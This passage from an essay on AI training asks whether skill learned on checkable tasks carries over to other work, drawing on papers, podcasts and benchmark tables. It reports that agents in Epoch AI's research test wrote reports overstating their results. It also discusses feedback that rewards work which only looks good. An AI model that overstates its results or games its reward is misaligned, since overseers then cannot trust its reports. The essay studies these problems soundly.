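Byrnes accepts that developers can fix today's agents by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward, and he expects this to keep working for some time. Cursor's repairs are examples of such fixes. The objection is about much more capable agents that pursue long-term goals, and neither side has experimental evidence about those. It gives little reason to doubt that measured consequences could keep a present-day coding agent on useful work, but we shouldn't assume that a method that corrects drift now will keep working as agents improve.

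### When feedback becomes another proxy

Human feedback corrects an agent's drift from useful tasks when the people giving it know something the grader doesn't, and when it is easier to satisfy them with good work than with work that only looks good. An engineer who runs the code and has to keep working with it can judge it well. A reader with three minutes for a long passage is likely to miss problems, and a user who clicks a heart icon may only be reacting to the tone.

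Developers can check whether feedback has become a proxy by keeping a second human judgement out of the reward. For example, a company that rewards an agent for edits that users keep could ask experienced maintainers to review a random sample of those edits from each major version. If users kept more edits while the maintainers approved a smaller share, training would be favouring edits that users keep but maintainers reject. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 50% to 40%, the company would need about 400 reviews per version. That is a lot of work for a few maintainers, but a tiny fraction of the feedback that users produce.

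The maintainers' verdicts would stay independent only as long as nobody trained a model on them. They would also need to have more influence on release decisions than the expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o did.

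## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to other work

Training on a skewed set of tasks does little harm if it also improves the agent's other work. The more skill carries over in this way, the weaker the case for human guidance.

In the earlier example of two pools of tasks, with groups of 8 rollouts, only 13% of the groups the policy learned from came from relevant tasks, and the rest came from puzzles. Suppose an agent divides its training time in the same proportions, and an hour on puzzles improves the target work as much as t hours on relevant tasks would. Then 100 hours of training are equivalent to 13 + 87t hours on relevant tasks.

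| Value of an hour on puzzles (t) | Equivalent hours of relevant practice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 91 |

A developer could make up for the skew by training for less than twice as long if t is 0.5, but would have to train for nearly eight times as long if t is 0. t can also fall during training, because an agent that has mastered the puzzles has little more to learn from them. It can even be negative, if habits that suit puzzles make the agent worse at other work.

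### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems only. One copy imitated a larger model's correct solutions. Another learned by group-relative reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. These are average scores, in per cent, on three groups of four tests:

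| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, facts and instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues print 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning model's average for other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.

Most of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%. Imitation raised it slightly more, to 68.6%. The original model may have scored so low because it often failed to answer in the expected form, which many kinds of training would fix. On the other three tests, which covered science, medicine and programming, reinforcement learning raised the average by 9.5 points and imitation raised it by 0.9.

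The test of following explicit instructions is probably the closest to everyday use. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised that score only from 69.2% to 70.0%, while imitation cut it to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities much less than imitation did, which may explain why the model kept skills the training didn't cover.

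### Which subjects benefit

Carry-over also depends on the subject being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 tasks from one subject at a time, and on all 18,000 tasks together.

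Training on other subjects improved the models' performance in mathematics, code and science, but the other three subjects improved little unless the models were trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because pre-training had included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any subject could bring that knowledge out. Training on other subjects helped less on the hardest mathematics and code tests. Training on the mixture of subjects worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better.

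They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a larger collection from all six subjects and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a public model of the same size that concentrates on mathematics. On a 2024 school mathematics competition, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5% and the broadly trained model scored 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, in which clues determine how to fill in a grid, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the broadly trained model scored 45.2%. The puzzles give partial credit, so a score this close to zero suggests that Open-Reasoner-Zero often failed to give an answer the grader could read, and it may be better at logic than its score implies.

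Choosing harder tasks can reduce carry-over. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model only on the harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on competition problems, compared with 15.8% after training on the full range. But it scored 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Its score was 3.0 points lower on one test involving tables and 3.5 points higher on another. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores would have chosen the harder set and missed the lower programming score.

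### Separating the tasks from the reward

Most comparisons between mathematics and open-ended requests change both the tasks and the grader. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a reference or from a reward model trained on human preferences. The scores are percentages:

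| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

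Training on mathematics helped with open-ended requests, but only about half as much as training on chat did. More checkable questions did not close the gap, as a public model trained with an answer checker on 46 times as many web questions scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter model and when a different model judged the answers.

Their results also give a rough value for t. Training on 1,000 chat requests raised the AlpacaEval score to 34.8%, slightly above the score from training on 5,000 mathematics problems with either reward. On this test, a mathematics problem therefore helped less than a fifth as much as a chat request. If t were 0.2 in the example above, 100 hours of skewed training would help as much as about 30 hours of relevant practice.

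Training on mathematics problems raised the programming score by 24 points, even though the problems included almost no programming. Chat training raised it by the same amount, so the gain may have little to do with mathematical skill carrying over. The reinforcement learning may instead have brought out an ability the model already had. On MATH500, Yin and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors rather than from better presentation of answers.

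*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. The model's score on MATH500, which was not part of the training, rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The original model scored so low largely because it did not follow the answer template. It had learned the template before reinforcement learning began, so the last ten points are better evidence of carry-over.

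Skill may also carry over better from mathematics to other subjects than the other way round. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for models trained on one subject and tested on another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum by 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training on other subjects didn't raise it in mathematics, and training on database queries lowered it by 4 points. But Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics did benefit from training on other subjects, so the direction of carry-over may depend on the model or on how researchers measure it.

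These experiments used fairly small models on tasks that mostly took a single response. Yin and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work. Most of the models, like those in *Absolute Zero*, also had little or no earlier reinforcement learning, which may have made gains easier to achieve. The few results from agents are less encouraging. For example, Liang and colleagues' software agent got slightly worse at command-line work when it trained on more repository issues.

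### Patel's case for repeatable tasks

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel argued that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A grindable task allows the restarts and many attempts that Karpathy listed, and many copies of an agent can also practice it in parallel, in a simulator that always behaves the same way. Current models need this because they learn so little from each attempt.

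Patel's main example was computer use. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, yet agents had improved more slowly at computer use than at coding. Patel thought one underrated reason was that a thousand agents can each have a copy of a code repository, but can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon's website without being blocked. Developers can build a copy of the website, and Patel expected faster progress once agents could build good copies themselves.

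No such copy exists for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun the events many times to find out which decision mattered. Patel accepted that enough practice in simulators might still produce a general problem-solver, and called this an open empirical question. As a reason for doubt, Patel cited a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, but admitted that this might be reading too much into the remark.

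Patel's alternative was for agents to learn on the job. An agent might spend a week on a project, and if the user approved of the result, training would build what the agent had learned into the underlying model. The agent could then take on slightly less familiar work and learn from that. This would still rely on skill carrying over, but only between similar kinds of work. It would also rely on the user's approval, so training could reward work that only looks good.

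### Greenblatt's case for transfer

Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was more optimistic in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Greenblatt's main example was AI research, which an agent can practise by improving a very small language model on eight graphics chips, with the model's prediction error as the score. Partial progress is visible, unlike in many mathematical proofs, and separate improvements usually add up. Greenblatt expected the transfer to full-scale research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". Decisions about very large experiments would be the hardest to learn, because researchers get only a few tries at them.

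Greenblatt said that current models are far better than people at some tasks with quick feedback and reasonably good at the rest of research, so they don't come across as narrow savants. As evidence of broad improvement, Greenblatt challenged Patel to find a field with hard-to-check results where models had not improved greatly since GPT-4. But developers also improved pre-training and collected many more human ratings during those years, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much practice on checkable tasks contributed.

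Greenblatt also suggested that a general skill might replace specific practice, because an agent trained in thousands of unfamiliar environments could learn to pick up new jobs quickly. Greenblatt estimated that current agents can understand a large codebase in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, but not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Models from early 2025 could match perhaps a day of a person's work. If that trend continues, an agent may need much less training on the specific work it will do. Patel replied that even very clever people are ineffective in fields they don't know, and doubted that a bright graduate could negotiate a treaty. Greenblatt thought a quick learner with time to prepare would do fairly well.

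### The dispute over expert data

Patel thought much of the recent progress came from experts' judgement, which companies had spent tens of billions of dollars building into training tasks and examples. If so, models improved because people steered them towards useful work, and it mattered less whether skills carried over from one kind of task to another. Patel pointed to a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, which sells software-engineering tasks.

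Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel compared data to oil, which accounts for about 1.5% of the economy but is still essential. Both points are sound, but spending doesn't show what would happen if developers had less expert data. Greenblatt estimated that cutting the data to a quarter of the current amount, which would undo the last two doublings, would not make a huge difference to AI research.

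Greenblatt attributed better environments mostly to developers' knowledge of which ones to build and to the AI models that help build them. Greenblatt also guessed that a random training environment looks very different from how people use the finished model, and that skills carrying over and a small amount of realistic data make up for the difference. If this is right, training needs fewer experts. It still needs somebody to decide which environments are worth building.

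In an experiment, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, combined public pre-training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. Patel reported that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and that the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers had found better ways to filter it and generate synthetic text. This is some evidence for Greenblatt's view of pre-training, but it doesn't show whether experts matter more for reinforcement-learning tasks, which was the main point of disagreement.

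Greenblatt suggested a better test, comparing two training pipelines that start from the same internet data. One would use current methods with hardly any experts, and the other would use 2024 methods with a great many. Greenblatt expected the pipeline with few experts to do quite well. This test would show whether better methods can make up for fewer experts. To measure how much the experts add, a developer would also need a third pipeline with current methods and many experts.

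### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's forecast

By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Two important reasons for the change were rapid progress in mathematics and signs that AI was already speeding up AI research. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February.

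Patel's new argument was that AI research has many checkable measures of progress, so an agent that is good at it could discover better learning methods, which would help with everything else. For example, developers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it later proved useful for many other things. Patel had not concluded that practice on checkable tasks makes a model good at everything, and later that month still called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that could solve famous mathematical problems but couldn't edit Patel's videos.

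If Patel is right, skill learned in mathematics only has to be good enough to improve AI research, and does not have to carry over directly to law or video editing. But the new methods from that research would still have to be applied to useful work. With a better learning method, an agent could learn a job faster from the same records, but it could also exploit a badly chosen reward faster.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems would set off an explosive improvement in AI software within three years, with compute and real-world data roughly fixed. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Erdil had expected general AI to take three decades, so the newer forecast is sooner if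 the two milestones are comparable.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, accepts much of the evidence for fast progress but doesn't share Patel's conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert predicts that models will be better than any person at engineering large computing systems within a few years. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make models very different in nature. All of these forecasts also depend on things other than carry-over, so a revised forecast is weak evidence about how far skill spreads.

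### Famous problems in mathematics

Training on checkable tasks can produce large gains within one subject, as it has in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems from a school competition. Patel recounts that in 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in 88 hours.

This result is evidence that practice on exercises can make an agent good at more than exercises, whereas Sutskever's contest student might have been expected to do much worse at research than at contests. But the system's skill carried over from easier proofs to harder ones, and a proof is right or wrong however hard it is to find. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether skill carries over to work that nobody can check quickly.

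In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argue that AI companies are pursuing the wrong goal. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal, and that using famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or discover new fields.

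It would be hard to train a model to find ideas that later prove fruitful, because a conceptual breakthrough can take a century to verify, as discussed in the Dwarkesh Podcast's June 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos. A developer could instead reward proofs that help other agents solve new problems, or proofs that mathematicians find illuminating. Both rewards would also be proxies, but they would measure understanding better than a count of solved problems.

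The medallists' complaint fits the argument that training drifts, because the models do what developers ask, yet the score doesn't measure what matters. But people chose this score, so more guidance from the same companies would not help unless they also changed their goal or gave mathematicians more say.

Patel thinks the complaint matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that make models better and don't need a deep theory of why those methods work. A measured improvement is then much closer to the real goal than a proof is in mathematics.

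### When agents do research

If Patel is right, agents should do especially well at research with a measurable target. Epoch AI tested this by asking agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Neither model had seen the human paper, and both wrote reports that overstated their results.

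In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These failures support the argument that training drifts, but only if better-chosen training tasks would have prevented them. In that case, they are failures of relevance. If an agent would have failed even after the same amount of practice on ideal tasks, it failed for lack of ability, and more human guidance would not be enough without a better model or learning method.

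The early stopping that Fu described was mainly a failure of relevance. Forcing those agents to continue helped a lot, so they could already do better work. The low scores in Epoch AI's test look more like a lack of ability, because the agents had a clear goal and could measure their progress towards it. Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests having the right idea wasn't enough.

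The overstated reports are harder to classify. Once an agent has its results, describing them honestly takes little research skill. Training may have rewarded convincing reports more than accurate ones, but Epoch AI's test doesn't show whether it did. The rejected papers are also ambiguous, because the agents may have practised engineering much more than research, or research may simply be harder. To find out, one could give the agents the researchers' objections and ask for a revision. The agents mainly lacked the right standard if a few comments made the work acceptable, and they probably lacked the ability if detailed comments made no difference.

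Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of them met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. A high score on that index is therefore not enough to make a model useful as an employee. The result does not show that training aimed the models at the wrong tasks, because even a model aimed at the right tasks can fall short.

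These results may soon be out of date. The models that achieved 15% and 2% are already older than the leading ones. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If newer models succeed without any change in the choice of training tasks, the earlier failures will look like a temporary lack of ability. The case for drift will be stronger if models keep improving on checkable research tasks while researchers keep rejecting the models' papers.

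### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train copies of one agent on different tasks and compare them on real projects. The agent should already have had extensive reinforcement learning, so that it no longer improves with almost any practice. Each copy would first get the same short training in the tools and answer formats it will need. Four versions would then be enough:

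- One copy trains on checkable tasks chosen only for how much the agent can learn from them.
- One trains on tasks that people choose for their relevance to the target work.
- One trains on tasks that a program chooses by comparing them with records of the target work.
- One gets no further training.

The experiment should hold fixed the total compute, number of tasks, update rule and grader accuracy. It should also match the tasks' starting pass rates. Otherwise, the relevant tasks might appear to help more only because they were harder. This problem made Sonwane and colleagues' comparison of realistic and artificial bugs difficult to interpret.

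The test projects should begin after training ends and include some work that no program can grade. The project owners would judge the results without knowing which copy produced them, then judge them again after using them for several months. With about 90 projects for each copy, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 30%. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more projects.

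If the copy trained for learnability alone matched the copy trained on human-chosen tasks, and both beat the untrained copy, skill would have carried over well enough that the choice of tasks mattered little. If it did worse than the copy trained on human-chosen tasks, relevance would matter, and the results from the copy trained on program-chosen tasks would show whether people have to choose the relevant tasks. If no trained copy beat the untrained one, the agent would probably lack the ability to do the work or to learn it from this kind of practice.

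Developers should repeat the comparison with several amounts of training. As training continues, the copy trained for learnability alone should fall further behind if agents drift, but catch up if general skill builds up instead.
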